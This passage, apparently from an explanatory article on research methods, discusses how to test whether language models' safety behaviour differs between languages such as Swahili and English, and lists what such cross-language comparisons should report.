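Open models are more useful as starting points for new training. For example, a team could repeat Neuwinger and colleagues' tuning of Apertus with only English safety examples, which would supply the comparison their study lacks without new pretraining. A team with more money could continue pretraining one copy on additional Swahili and another on additional English, then tune each copy both ways. That would be a small version of the full design, if Swahili text added late in training has the same effect as Swahili text mixed in from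 the start.

With a closed model, testers can precisely measure the gap users see between languages and rule out causes outside the model. They can have native speakers rewrite the prompts, raise the limit on answer length, change the script, translate only the system prompt, and repeat everything at several sampling settings if the provider allows it. If a gap remains after these tests, it probably comes from the model or the company's filters, but testers can't tell how much is due to pretraining and how much to safety tuning. Comparing an old version with a new one doesn't help, because the company may have changed both stages of training.

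Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, so a tester could train one copy on Swahili safety examples and another on ordinary Swahili instructions. If the gap closed only in the first copy, developers would know how to fix it but not what had caused it, because safety examples can close a gap that a lack of them didn't cause.

### What a comparison between languages should report

Readers can judge a gap much better if the researchers state:

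- the exact model version, the date, the system prompt and any known filters;
- who translated the prompts, who checked them, and how the results change with a second translation;
- the number of tokens in each language's prompts and answers, the limit on answer length, and how many answers hit it;
- the sampling settings, the number of repeats, and how much two runs in the same language differ;
- the result in each language with its margin of error, as well as the gap;
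- separate counts of refusals, harmful answers, and off-topic or wrong-language answers, on both harmful and harmless prompts;
- how often the judge disagrees with native speakers in each language;
- sentence-level surprisal on parallel text, if the comparison is about prediction;
- for open models, each language's pretraining share with its unit, and the number of safety examples in each language;
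- for newly trained models, the number of seeds and the result for every combination of conditions.
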